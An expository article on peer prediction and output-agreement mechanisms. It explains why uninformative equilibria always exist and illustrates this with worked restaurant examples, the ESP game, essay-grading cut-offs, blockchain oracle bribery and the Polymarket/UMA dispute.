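# Uninformative equilibria in peer prediction and output-agreement mechanisms

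## Paying for answers that nobody can check

Peer prediction methods pay people to report what they saw or what they think when nobody has the correct answer to check their reports against. Each person's payment depends on how their report relates to other people's reports. The simplest method, output agreement, pays two people when their answers match. The ESP game, an online game that collected image labels, worked this way. More elaborate methods pay a person according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

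Such a method can always sustain outcomes other than honesty. If everyone answers "yes" to every question without looking, everyone collects the full payment under output agreement, and anyone who alone switched to honest answers would lose money on each question where the honest answer was "no". Game theorists call an outcome an equilibrium when no participant can do better by changing only their own behaviour. This equilibrium is uninformative because the reports would be the same whatever the participants had seen. In the simplest methods it also pays more than honesty, and much of the research on peer prediction since the early 2000s has been an attempt to deal with this problem.

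### Why a flat fee gives no reason to look

Organizations sometimes need answers that they cannot check. A website may ask whether a restaurant was noisy, a company may ask whether an image is violent, and an online course with thousands of students may have them grade one another's essays because the staff cannot read them all. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) uses all three examples. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds conference reviewing and the human comparisons of chatbot responses that developers use in training. Checking may be impossible because there is no fact to check (as with a personal preference), because the fact lies far in the future, or because establishing it would take as much work as doing the job again.

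The obvious arrangement is a fixed fee per answer. Suppose the fee is 1.00 and a careful look costs the worker 0.20 in time and attention. A careful worker nets 0.80, while one who clicks the first option nets 1.00. The size of the fee doesn't affect this difference, since both workers collect it. Lehmann (2024) makes the general point in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that if payment is unconditional, any costly effort is irrational for someone who cares only about the payment. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, observe that the temptation is even larger for a worker with a queue of tasks, because skipping the effort also raises the hourly rate.

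People do behave this way, at least sometimes. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) reports that users of the news site Slashdot earned "karma" points for rating comments. Staff noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments, and called this vote dumping. More recently, workers have handed tasks to language models. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did so in a text summarisation task.

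A flat fee doesn't make people lie, but it gives them no reason to be honest or careful, so the quality of their answers depends on goodwill. People do sometimes help others without being paid for it. Miller and colleagues also note, for example, that eBay users left feedback on more than half of the transactions in a large sample from 1999, although the feedback benefited strangers.

If the buyer could check even a random few of the answers, they could pay for accuracy, and honesty would be each worker's best policy whatever the other workers did. Without checks, the buyer can only compare workers' reports with each other. This can work because two people who look at the same thing tend to see related things. But it also makes the payment scheme a game, because each worker's best report now depends on what the others report.

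### The vocabulary of the game

A *signal* is what a participant privately observes about a task, such as "this restaurant was noisy". A *report* is what the participant tells the mechanism, which may differ from the signal. A *mechanism without verification* is a rule that calculates payments from the reports without using a known correct answer. The rule may also use general knowledge about how signals tend to go together, but not the signals themselves.

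Participants start from a *common prior*, meaning that before observing anything, they all hold the same probability distribution over everyone's signals. This is a strong assumption, and Witkowski and Parkes think it unreasonable in practice. Most of the theory relies on it anyway, because it makes it possible to calculate what a participant who has seen one signal should believe about the signals others have seen.

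A *strategy* specifies which report the person gives after each signal, or the probabilities with which they choose among reports. With two possible signals and two possible reports, there are four strategies without randomness: report the signal, report the opposite, always report 1, and always report 2. The last two are *uninformative strategies*, meaning that the distribution of reports is the same whatever the signal. Choosing the report by coin toss after either signal is also uninformative.

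A set of strategies, one for each participant, is an *equilibrium* (in full, a Bayes-Nash equilibrium) if no participant expects to gain by changing only their own strategy. It is *strict* if each would expect to lose by doing so. In a *truthful equilibrium* everyone reports their signal, and in an *uninformative equilibrium* everyone uses an uninformative strategy.

Under a flat fee, every answer earns the same, so every set of strategies is an equilibrium, including honesty, and none is strict. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, give practical reasons for wanting a strict equilibrium. Ticking "(a)" for every question may be easier than thinking about the answers, so honesty needs to pay more than ticking "(a)", not just the same. Online labour markets are also noisy, and a definite loss from carelessness may produce cleaner answers.

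Finally, in a *relabelling*, everyone applies the same one-to-one swap of answers, such as saying "quiet" for noisy and "noisy" for quiet. The reports then carry the same information as honest ones, but under the wrong names.

### A numerical example

Two people visit the same restaurant on different evenings. Each privately observes whether it is noisy (1) or quiet (2). The probabilities below, taken from a different example by Shnayder and colleagues, form the common prior.

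| | Second person sees 1 | Second person sees 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person sees 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| First person sees 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The two agree with probability 0.70 and differ with probability 0.30. Before going, each expects the other to see 1 with probability 0.55. Afterwards the beliefs change. Write P(1|1) for the probability that the other person saw 1, given that one saw 1 oneself. Then

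P(1|1) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.727 and P(2|2) = 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.667.

So someone who found the place noisy assigns a probability of 0.273 to the other person having found it quiet, and someone who found it quiet assigns 0.333 to the other having found it noisy. Either way, the best guess is that the other person had the same experience. This isn't true for every prior. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a rater who had a bad experience with a product still assigns a probability of about 0.54 to the next rater having a good one.

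The table covers two people only, and some mechanisms need three or more. To extend it one has to say where the correlation comes from. Suppose that restaurants come in two kinds, equally common, and that visitors to a given restaurant form their impressions independently of one another. Let a fraction *a* of visitors see 1 at the first kind and a fraction *b* at the second. Matching the table requires

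(*a* + *b*) / 2 = 0.55 and (*a*² + *b*²) / 2 = 0.40.

The two fractions therefore have a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.40 − 0.55² = 0.0975, so each lies √0.0975 = 0.312 from the mean. The fraction of people who see 1 is *a* = 0.862 at a noisy restaurant and *b* = 0.238 at a quiet one.

This version also shows why one person's signal helps predict another's. A visitor who saw 1 assigns probability 0.862 / (0.862 + 0.238) = 0.784 to the restaurant being the noisy kind, and so expects the next visitor to see 1 with probability 0.784 × 0.862 + 0.216 × 0.238 = 0.727, as in the table. Each visitor's signal is evidence about the restaurant, and therefore about what other visitors see, and peer prediction relies entirely on this connection.

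### Why the empty equilibrium is always there

Researchers had noticed uninformative equilibria in several mechanisms before anyone proved they were unavoidable. Waggoner and Chen describe the general claim as a suspected folk theorem. Their paper, which also contains results on what output agreement can elicit, proves the claim in its third theorem for every mechanism without verification.

Any such mechanism with *n* participants pays participant *i* an amount *h*ᵢ(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) when the reports are *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. Let *G* be the original game, with signals, and let *G*′ be the game without them, in which each participant just picks a report and the payments are the same *h*ᵢ. *G*′ is a game of complete information, in which nobody knows anything that the others do not. The theorem is that *G* has an uninformative equilibrium if and only if *G*′ has a Nash equilibrium, that is, a choice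 of (possibly random) reports from which nobody gains by deviating alone.

An uninformative strategy in *G* is a single probability distribution over reports, which the participant uses after every signal. A strategy in *G*′ is also a single distribution over reports, so the uninformative strategy profiles of *G* correspond one to one with the strategy profiles of *G*′. It remains to show that the uninformative equilibria of *G* correspond to the equilibria of *G*′.

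Suppose that every participant *j* other than *i* draws a report from a distribution *p*ⱼ that does not depend on *j*'s signal. If *i* has seen signal *s* and reports *r*, the expected payment to *i* is the sum of *h*ᵢ over all combinations of the others' reports, with each combination weighted by its probability, the product of the *p*ⱼ. The signal *s* does not appear in this sum, because the payment rule depends only on reports and the others' reports do not depend on anyone's signal. Each report therefore has the same expected payment after every signal, and this is also its expected payment in *G*′.

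So if *p*ᵢ is a best reply in *G*′, it is a best reply in *G* after every signal, and no strategy that uses the signal can beat it. Conversely, if *p*ᵢ is a best reply in *G* after every signal, it is a best reply in *G*′. Applying this to each participant proves both directions of the theorem.

In the restaurant example, a visitor who saw 2 has good reason to think that the other visitor also saw 2. But this is useless if the other visitor reports 1 regardless. Even a designer who knows the common prior cannot avoid this problem, because the proof allows *h*ᵢ to depend on the prior in any way.

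The remaining question is whether *G*′ has a Nash equilibrium. *A generalization of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* restates the classical version of Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game if players may randomise. Any mechanism with finitely many participants and finitely many possible reports therefore has an uninformative equilibrium. If the reports come from a continuous range, such as probabilities between 0 and 1, an equilibrium still exists when the range is closed and bounded and the payments vary continuously with the reports. Outside those conditions, the correspondence between *G* and *G*′ still holds, but the existence of an equilibrium needs a separate argument.

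The theorem needs its proviso about randomising. A designer could remove every equilibrium in which people repeat a fixed answer by paying Ann 1 when the two reports match and paying Ben 1 when they differ. Whatever pair of fixed answers they give, one of them would gain by switching. But if both choose their reports by tossing a fair coin, each expects 0.50 whatever they report, so neither can gain by deviating, and their impressions of the restaurant are irrelevant. The rule is useless in any case, because if Ann reported honestly, Ben would report the opposite of what he saw. The same limit applies to more serious designs. Shnayder and colleagues credit Jurca and Faltings with a scheme using three peers that removes the uninformative equilibria in fixed answers, but by the theorem a randomised one must remain.

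### Relabellings survive too

A different argument shows that designers cannot reliably make honesty pay more than a relabelling. In the restaurant example, if both visitors swap their answers, the mechanism receives two 1s with probability 0.30, two 2s with probability 0.40, and a disagreement with probability 0.30. In a second world, where the table is the same except that 1 and 2 have changed places, honest visitors would produce reports with these same probabilities, and visitors who swap would produce reports that look just like honest ones from the first world.

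A payment rule that does not use the prior must pay the same amounts for the same reports. So if honesty earns more than swapping in the first world, it earns less in the second. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove this for any number of signals. For every mechanism that does not use the prior and every relabelling, there is some prior under which the relabelling pays at least as much as honesty.

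This is why the stronger guarantees in the field usually allow a shared relabelling to pay as much as honesty. Few researchers worry about this, because everyone would have to settle on the same relabelling, and in mechanisms where the two tie they would gain nothing by it. Constant answers are a more serious concern because they are easy to find and save the effort of looking.

### What a designer can still change

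The empty equilibrium exists under any ordinary payment rule, so its existence is little help in judging a particular mechanism. Mechanisms differ in three other ways, and a designer has some control over each.

In early mechanisms, people could often earn more in an uninformative equilibrium than by being honest. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings that with two people, one task and two possible answers, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. They conclude that introducing payments might lead people who would otherwise have been honest to misreport. Later designs make honesty pay more. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies payment rules under which statistically independent reports earn exactly zero on average. Constant answers and coin tosses are both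 independent in this sense, so the uninformative equilibrium still exists but pays nothing on average.

Making an uninformative equilibrium pay less does not eliminate it. When everyone else always answers 1, a participant considers what they can earn by deviating alone, even if the whole group would earn more by being honest. If deviating alone loses money, the equilibrium is strict and the group is stuck. If some deviation loses nothing, the equilibrium is weak, and a participant with even a slight preference for honesty can leave it. Nash's theorem guarantees only that some equilibrium exists, perhaps a randomised one, and a randomised equilibrium is never strict because every report in the mixture earns the same. A mechanism's uninformative equilibria could therefore all be weak. The effort of looking at the item undermines this a little, because a participant who looks while the others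 toss coins earns nothing extra for it.

The definition of an equilibrium leaves open whether a real group would ever reach it. One way to study this is to model how behaviour changes over time, as *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) does. In its model, a small fraction of participants switch at each step to the best reply to what the rest are doing. An equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows. This test applies to both honest and uninformative equilibria. If the honest equilibrium is unstable, a few careless participants may be enough to start moving the population away from it, even when honesty pays well.

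## Output agreement: paying two people to match

Output agreement became well known through the ESP game. Von Ahn and Dabbish introduced the game in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), when software could not reliably recognise what a picture showed.

The game's website paired two strangers at random and showed both the same image. Each typed words without seeing what the other typed. As soon as both had typed the same word, they scored points, the word became a label for the image, and they moved on to the next one. A pair had two and a half minutes to get through 15 images. Labels from an image's earlier games became "taboo words" that the players could not use. Players had instructions to think like their partner, but none to describe the image. They described it anyway because the image was the only thing they shared, which made describing it the easiest way to match.

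Between August and December 2003, 13,630 players produced nearly 1.3 million labels for 293,760 images. Von Ahn and Dabbish then showed 15 people six labels for each of 20 images. On average, these raters said they would use 5.1 of the six labels to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and they thought 0.1 had nothing to do with the image.

The inventors also recognised the uninformative equilibrium, in which a large group of players agrees, for instance through a post on a popular website, to type "a" for every image. Random pairing made this harder to arrange, and a sudden fall in the average time to a match would reveal it. The site could then replace live partners with recordings of earlier games, against which typing "a" fails. It could also ban a word for the rest of a session once a pair had matched on it. Cheats might respond by typing "one" for the first image and "two"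 for the second, but the site could keep such labels out of its data by waiting until several pairs had matched on the same word for the same image. These defences mostly obstruct coordination or filter the results, and they leave the basic reward for matching unchanged.

In Waggoner and Chen's more general definition of output agreement, the designer chooses a measure of distance between two answers and a payment that falls as the distance grows. For example, two people might transcribe the same thirty seconds of speech and each receive a fixed sum minus the number of edits needed to turn one transcript into the other. With only two possible answers, the rule amounts to paying for a match.

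### What matching pays

Suppose each of the two restaurant visitors receives 1 if their reports match and 0 if they differ. The table gives the average payment to each when both use the same strategy, and what one would earn by switching alone.

| What both visitors do | Payment to each | Payment to one who switches alone |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.70 | 0.55 (to always 1) |
| Swap the two answers | 0.70 | 0.55 (to always 2) |
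| Always report 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 (to honesty) |
| Always report 2 | 1.00 | 0.45 (to honesty) |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 (to anything) |

Honesty is a strict equilibrium because, after either signal, the other visitor probably saw the same thing. Always reporting 1 and always reporting 2 are also strict equilibria, and each pays 0.30 more than honesty even though the reports are uninformative. Tossing a coin is a third uninformative equilibrium, but it is weak and pays less than honesty.

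Honesty is more fragile than it appears in the table because looking has a cost. Against an honest partner, a visitor who looks carefully earns 0.70 and one who always says 1 earns 0.55, so looking adds only 0.15. If a careful look costs 0.20, as in the earlier flat-fee example, honesty is no longer an equilibrium. The buyer could restore it by paying more than 1.33 per match. At 1.40, an honest pair would net 0.78 each, while a pair who always said 1 would net 1.40 each.

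### When the honest answer is a rare one

With other priors honesty fails even if looking costs nothing. Suppose that two people both see 1 with probability 0.80 and both see 2 with probability 0.04, and that each of the two ways of differing has probability 0.08. For someone who has seen 2, the probability that the other person also saw 2 is

P(2|2) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.08) = 0.333.

So a person who sees 2 should report 1, which matches an honest partner with probability 0.667. Seeing 2 raises the probability that the other person also saw 2 from 0.12 to 0.333, but 1 is still the most probable report, and output agreement rewards the most probable report. Two honest people would earn 0.84 each, and either could earn 0.88 by always reporting 1 if the other stayed honest.

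This doesn't require collusion, because each person has a reason to drop the rare answer even if they expect the other to be honest. If 2 stands for "the food made me ill", the payment discourages the reports that future customers most need. In general, when there are two answers and a payment of 1 for a match, honesty is an equilibrium only if a person who sees either signal believes there is at least a 50% chance that the other saw the same one.

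### "Bird" instead of "woodcock"

An ESP player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the partner may not know the species. Waggoner and Chen, who use this example, conclude that output agreement can reliably obtain *common knowledge*, but not everything people know. Common knowledge is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.

Waggoner and Chen describe a person's knowledge by which states of the world the person can tell apart. Their longer treatment, *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (2013), gives an example with three states. One player can tell state 1 from the others but cannot tell 2 from 3. If the second player can tell all three apart, it is common knowledge whether the state is 1. If the second player can only tell state 3 from the other two, nothing is common knowledge except that one of the three states holds. In state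 2, for instance, the first player knows that the state isn't 1, but the second player does not.

Waggoner and Chen's first theorem is that output agreement always has a strict equilibrium in which both people give the correct answer based on common knowledge alone. Both answer the same question from the same information, so their answers match in every state and they receive the maximum payment. Anyone who answered differently would put some distance between the two answers and be paid less. The theorem holds for any question and any pattern of knowledge, so the designer doesn't need to know anything about the participants.

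How useful this guarantee is depends on how much is common knowledge. Nearly everyone can tell a bird from a car, and everyone knows this, so image labels can be informative. In the restaurant example, every combination of signals is possible, so nothing beyond the prior is common knowledge. Under the prior alone, the more likely experience is 1, with probability 0.55, so the theorem guarantees the equilibrium in which both visitors always say 1. Honesty is also an equilibrium, but only because of the particular numbers in the prior.

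The second theorem is that no mechanism without verification can guarantee a strict equilibrium based on anything more than common knowledge, unless it restricts what participants may know. Suppose one participant is an ornithologist and the others cannot tell birds apart. The others' reports have the same distribution whatever the species, so a report that earns the ornithologist the most for a woodcock also earns her the most for a snipe, and she has no strict incentive to distinguish them. Mechanisms that elicit private signals have to rely on assumptions that rule out such cases.

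### Reasoning from honesty to a constant answer

A sensible player might start from the honest answer, work out the best reply to it, then the best reply to that, and continue until nothing changes. Waggoner and Chen examine where this reasoning leads. In their main example, Amanda and Ben are asked which of two symbols is more likely to be correct, and they receive 1 for matching.

| State | Probability | Right symbol | What Amanda learns | What Ben learns |
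|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | star | A | A or B |
| B | 0.35 | triangle | B or C | A or B |
| C | 0.25 | triangle | B or C | C |

Suppose Amanda is honest, saying "star" in state A and "triangle" otherwise. When Ben learns "A or B", he assigns A a probability of 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.533, so he says "star". When he learns "C", he says "triangle". These are also his honest answers.

Amanda now chooses her best reply to Ben. When she learns "B or C", she is certain that the triangle is right. But Ben will say "star" in state B, which has probability 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.583. So she also says "star", which means she now says it in every state. Ben's best reply is then to say "star" in every state too, and the process stops.

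This equilibrium is uninformative. It is also a false consensus, because the triangle is right 60% of the time. In state C both players know that the triangle is right, but both say "star". Waggoner and Chen extend the example so that the triangle is almost always right and the players still always say "star".

The same reasoning gives a better result for questions about averages. Waggoner and Chen prove that if the payment falls with the square of the difference between two numerical reports, repeated best replies converge to the answer based on common knowledge. They find this encouraging, but in the restaurant example it again leads to reports that carry no information about the visit. Each visitor is asked what fraction of visitors find the place noisy. The honest estimate is 0.73 after a noisy evening and 0.33 after a quiet one. The best reply to an honest partner is the visitor's expectation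 of the partner's estimate, which is 0.62 after a noisy evening and 0.46 after a quiet one. The best replies to those reports are 0.58 and 0.52, and further replies converge to 0.55, the estimate both visitors would have given before going.

### Easy words in the ESP game

Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, study a milder loss of information. In their model, a player first chooses between low and high effort. A low-effort player draws words only from the most common ones that fit the image, while a high-effort player draws from all the words that fit. The player then chooses the order in which to type them.

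If players only want to match as early as possible, making a low effort and typing the most common words first is a strict equilibrium unless all words are equally frequent. Low effort is the best choice even against a partner who makes a high effort and types the common words first. The original scoring gives the same points for any match, so players have roughly this preference.

Data from Google's version of the game fit the prediction. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic argue in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that the game encourages obvious labels, many of which a language model could deduce from the labels already there. Jain and Parkes describe how Weber et al. tested this with a program that guessed the next label from the taboo words alone. On images with at least one taboo word, the program agreed with a human player 81% of the time. Of the images labelled "guy", 81% were also labelled "man".

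These labels are true, unlike an "a" on every image. Jain and Parkes's model explains why honest labels can be so shallow. It can't show whether players would ignore the image altogether, because it only allows them to type words that fit the image.

One remedy is to make players prefer matches on rare words. Typing the rarest words first then becomes an equilibrium. High effort also becomes an equilibrium if word frequencies follow the steep pattern typical of English and each step to a rarer word adds the same number of points.

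The same idea can fix the example with the rare answer. Suppose a match on 1 pays 1 and a match on 2 pays *w*. Someone who saw 2 prefers honesty if 0.333*w* exceeds 0.667, and someone who saw 1 prefers it if 0.909 exceeds 0.091*w*. Any *w* between 2 and 10 makes honesty a strict equilibrium, although the designer has to know the prior well enough to choose it. With *w* = 3, honest people earn 0.80 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.92 on average, but two people who always answer 2 each earn 3.

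### A cut-off that drifts

In the original restaurant example, honesty can remain the best strategy even if some visitors answer carelessly. If a fraction *f* of the other visitors always say 1 and the rest are honest, someone who saw 2 and says so matches with probability 0.667(1 − *f*). This is more than one half as long as *f* is below 0.25, so someone who cares only about the payment should still say 2.

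This margin comes from assuming that each person can have only one of two impressions. Real impressions vary by degrees, and *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* finds that output agreement behaves much worse when they do. In the paper's leading example, each grader's impression of an essay is the sum of the essay's quality and the grader's own error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The instructor asks graders to report "high" if their impression exceeds 0.1 and "low" otherwise.

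If the game has only two signals, each grader is more likely to match by reporting her own side of the cut-off. A grader on the high side gives another grader a probability of about 0.64 of being there too, and a grader on the low side gives 0.69. But a grader whose impression is 0.11, just above the cut-off, is slightly more likely to match by reporting "low". Half the variation in impressions is error, so she expects another grader's impression to be around 0.055, which is below the cut-off.

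If the other grader uses a cut-off of 0.1, a grader is indifferent between the two reports when she expects the other's impression to be exactly 0.1, which happens when her own is 0.2. Her best reply is therefore a cut-off of 0.2, the best reply to 0.2 is 0.4, and so on. The paper approximates gradual adjustment by moving the shared cut-off a little towards the best reply each round. If it moves a tenth of the way each time, it passes 2 after 32 rounds, and the share of "high" reports falls from 47% to about 7%. Eventually everyone reports "low". A cut-off that starts below 0 drifts the other way, until everyone reports "high".

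Only a cut-off of exactly 0 stays where it is, and any small error sets it moving, so in this example the one informative cut-off is unstable and both constant answers are stable. More generally, let *G*(*x*) be the probability that someone with impression *x* assigns to another person's impression being lower. A finite cut-off can be an equilibrium only where *G* equals one half, because a person exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent. The equilibrium is unstable if *G* is rising there and stable if *G* is falling.

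People with very high impressions usually expect others' impressions to be lower, and people with very low impressions usually expect them to be higher. So *G* usually rises from near 0 to near 1, which makes the constant answers stable and at least one cut-off in between unstable. In the paper's simulations, skewed distributions moved the equilibrium cut-off but did not make it stable. Distributions with several peaks can have some stable cut-offs.

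The model assumes that graders respond to any gain from misreporting, however small, and at first the gain is tiny. At a cut-off of 0.1, a grader just above it improves her chance of matching by only 0.03 if she misreports, so a modest preference for honesty would stop the drift there. At a cut-off of 1, the gain is 0.32. An instructor who wants "high" to mean exceptional therefore has to rely much more on the graders' preference for honesty.

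### Voting on facts for money

Some blockchain systems use a version of output agreement to settle financial contracts. A program on a blockchain can transfer money, but it has no direct access to facts such as the temperature in Berlin or the price of a currency, so it needs an *oracle*, a procedure that supplies them. *SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) proposed a vote. Each participant submits a scrambled version of a number and reveals the original in the next round, so that nobody can copy. The program sorts the numbers and pays everyone whose number falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

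The name SchellingCoin refers to Thomas Schelling's idea that people who need to coordinate without talking choose whatever option stands out. Buterin hoped the truth would stand out most, since strangers would struggle to settle on any particular lie. He realised that someone with 1% of the votes could announce a false value and offer a tiny bonus to anyone who joined in. In theory everyone should accept, but he considered this absurd in practice.

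A year later, Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, took a related bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, much more seriously. Suppose the true answer to a question is 0 and the oracle pays 1 to everyone who votes with the majority. An attacker promises 1.01 to everyone who votes 1, but only if the majority votes 0.

| | Majority votes 0 | Majority votes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for voting 0 | 1 | 0 |
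| Payment for voting 1 | 1.01, from the attacker | 1, from the oracle |

Voting 1 now pays more whatever the others do. If everyone chooses the higher payment, the majority votes 1 and the attacker owes nothing. Voters don't have to expect the attack to succeed, as long as they believe the attacker would pay them if it failed.

Buterin discusses requiring voters to put down a deposit that they lose if they are in the minority, with more at stake the closer the vote. The bribe then has to exceed the deposit, so the attacker needs far more capital, although the attack still costs nothing if it works. He also considers having honest voters split their votes, so that they collect some of the bribe while the true answer still wins. This fails because each voter would earn more by always taking the bribe. He concedes that enough altruism might keep such systems working anyway.

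Bribery can produce a false consensus in which voters all know the true answer but still vote for the one the attacker chose. In the ordinary uninformative equilibrium, nobody needs to look at the question, and the shared answer may be right by luck.

A disputed vote in March 2025 produced an apparent false consensus without any known bribe. Polymarket, a website for betting on real events with cryptocurrency, sends contested outcomes to a system called UMA, whose token holders vote on them. According to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*, votes stay secret until the end, and those who vote with the minority pay a financial penalty. Bettors had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. The market settled on "yes", although the two countries had reached no official agreement.

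According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, bettors challenged the outcome, but a large token holder cast many "yes" votes and the outcome stood. ForkLog, relaying a post by the news account Wu Blockchain, put this holder's votes at 5 million tokens in three accounts, about 25% of the total. Since that is not a majority, other holders must have voted "yes" too. They may have believed "yes" was correct, or expected it to win and wanted to avoid the penalty.

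UMA's voters were not in an uninformative equilibrium. They don't give the same answer to every question, and DL News reports that the system has settled thousands of disputes without incident. The theory of output agreement also assumes that participants care only about the payment for agreeing, but a token holder may have money on the outcome. Buterin warned in 2014 that people who used a price feed might skew their reports to it. Critics saw the same danger in UMA, where large token holders could collude with bettors. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

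UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion. He argued that holders want their tokens to gain value and that manipulation would make them worthless. This gives holders a reason to be honest that plain output agreement lacks, though it is weakest for someone who would win more on a single bet than they would lose on their tokens.

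## Peer prediction with a scoring rule, and attempts to repair it

Output agreement rewards the most probable answer, so someone who falls ill at a restaurant where illness is rare earns more by reporting that they didn't. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed the first peer prediction mechanism, published in 2005, to fix this. Participants still give one simple report, but the mechanism uses it to forecast what another participant will report, and pays according to the quality of that forecast. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, even for people with rare experiences. However, the uninformative equilibria remain, and at least one of them usually pays more than honest reporting.

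### Paying for a forecast

Suppose a visitor has to state the probability *q* that another visitor will report 1. Paying *q* if the other report is 1 and 1 − *q* if it is 2 would reward exaggeration. Someone who believes the probability is 0.727 would expect 0.603 from saying so and 0.727 from claiming to be certain.

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecast is the forecaster's real belief. It is strictly proper if every other forecast earns less. One example is the Brier rule, which Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) use in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*. In their version, the forecaster receives

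2*q* − *q*² − (1 − *q*)² if the other report is 1, and

2(1 − *q*) − *q*² − (1 − *q*)² if it is 2.

If the forecaster's real belief is *p*, the expected payment works out as

1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) − 2(*q* − *p*)².

The forecast *q* appears only in the last term, which penalizes distance from *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 0.727 now expects a score of 0.603 from reporting 0.727 and 0.455 from reporting 1.

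Many other rules are strictly proper. The logarithmic rule, for example, pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Multiplying a strictly proper rule by a positive number or adding a constant keeps it strictly proper. Miller and colleagues see no clear reason to prefer one rule in general, but they warn that the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero.

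### How a report becomes a forecast

The mechanism's operator, whom Miller and colleagues call the centre, has to know the common prior. For each participant, the centre picks another participant as a reference. It works out what the first participant would believe about the reference's signal if their own report were honest, and scores this belief against the reference's actual report.

In the restaurant example, the centre converts a report of 1 into a forecast of 0.727 that the other visitor will report 1, and a report of 2 into a forecast of 0.333. The Brier rule then gives four possible payments.

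| | Other visitor reports 1 | Other visitor reports 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 0.851 | −0.058 |
| Report 2 | 0.111 | 0.778 |

Suppose the other visitor is honest. Someone who saw 1 expects a score of 0.603 from reporting 1 and 0.293 from reporting 2. Someone who saw 2 expects 0.556 from reporting 2 and 0.245 from reporting 1. Lying lowers the expected score by 2(0.727 − 0.333)² = 0.310 in both cases, so honesty is a strict equilibrium. The average score from honesty is 0.55 × 0.603 + 0.45 × 0.556 = 0.582.

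The general proof assumes that the reference person is honest, so a participant's belief about that person's report is the same as her belief about that person's signal. If she reports honestly, the centre uses this belief as her forecast. A false report makes the centre use a different forecast, which earns her less under a strictly proper rule. The proof requires different signals to lead to different beliefs about the reference person's signal, a condition that Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. They show that when products differ in the signals they produce, this condition fails only by numerical coincidence.

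This argument does not require a participant to think that others probably agree with her. In the earlier example with a rare answer, someone who saw 2 assigns probability 0.667 to the other person having seen 1, while someone who saw 1 assigns it 0.909. Under the Brier rule, the person who saw 2 expects a score of 0.556 from reporting honestly and 0.438 from reporting 1, because reporting 1 would commit her to the overconfident forecast of 0.909. Miller and colleagues give a similar example with the logarithmic rule, in which a rater who had a bad experience but expects the next rater to have a good one scores −0.69 for honesty and −0.75 for lying.

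The centre can also pay for effort. Against an honest partner, a restaurant visitor who never looks can earn at most 0.442, by always reporting 1. Looking therefore adds 0.140, which doesn't cover the cost of 0.20 assumed earlier. If the centre multiplies all payments by 1.5, looking adds 0.210 and honesty is an equilibrium again.

### What the centre has to know

Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. This works if earlier raters were honest, but the centre can't learn how signals are correlated from a history of constant answers. Participants may also know things that the centre doesn't. For example, a reviewer who recognises the other members of a panel may predict their reports better than the centre can, and may distort her report to bring the centre's forecast closer to her own. Miller and colleagues propose asking for such knowledge separately, ideally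 before the reviewer sees the item.

*Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) finds that several mechanisms that are truthful with two signals also have problems when impressions vary by degrees. Suppose the centre scores the essay graders from the previous section with Brier payments, calculated on the assumption that everyone uses the official cut-off of 0.1. A grader then does best to report "high" whenever she thinks another grader has more than a 0.481 chance of doing so. At an impression of exactly 0.1 she puts that chance at 0.484, so she should also report "high" for impressions slightly below the cut-off. The best reply to a cut-off of 0.1 is 0.085, the best reply to that is 0.054, and later replies keep falling. The cut-off therefore drifts towards everyone reporting "high", whereas under output agreement it drifted the other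 way.

Miller and colleagues had partly anticipated this. For products of two types, where higher signals always favour the better type, they show how to divide the signals into ranges so that reporting the right range is an equilibrium. But they choose the ranges to suit the payments, and an instructor may want different ones.

### Why a constant answer pays more

If both restaurant visitors always report 1, each earns 0.851, and if both always report 2, each earns 0.778. A visitor who switched alone would earn only 0.111 in the first case and −0.058 in the second, so both constant profiles are strict equilibria. Both also pay more than honest reporting, which earns each visitor 0.582, because two honest visitors have different experiences 30% of the time and mismatched reports earn low payments.

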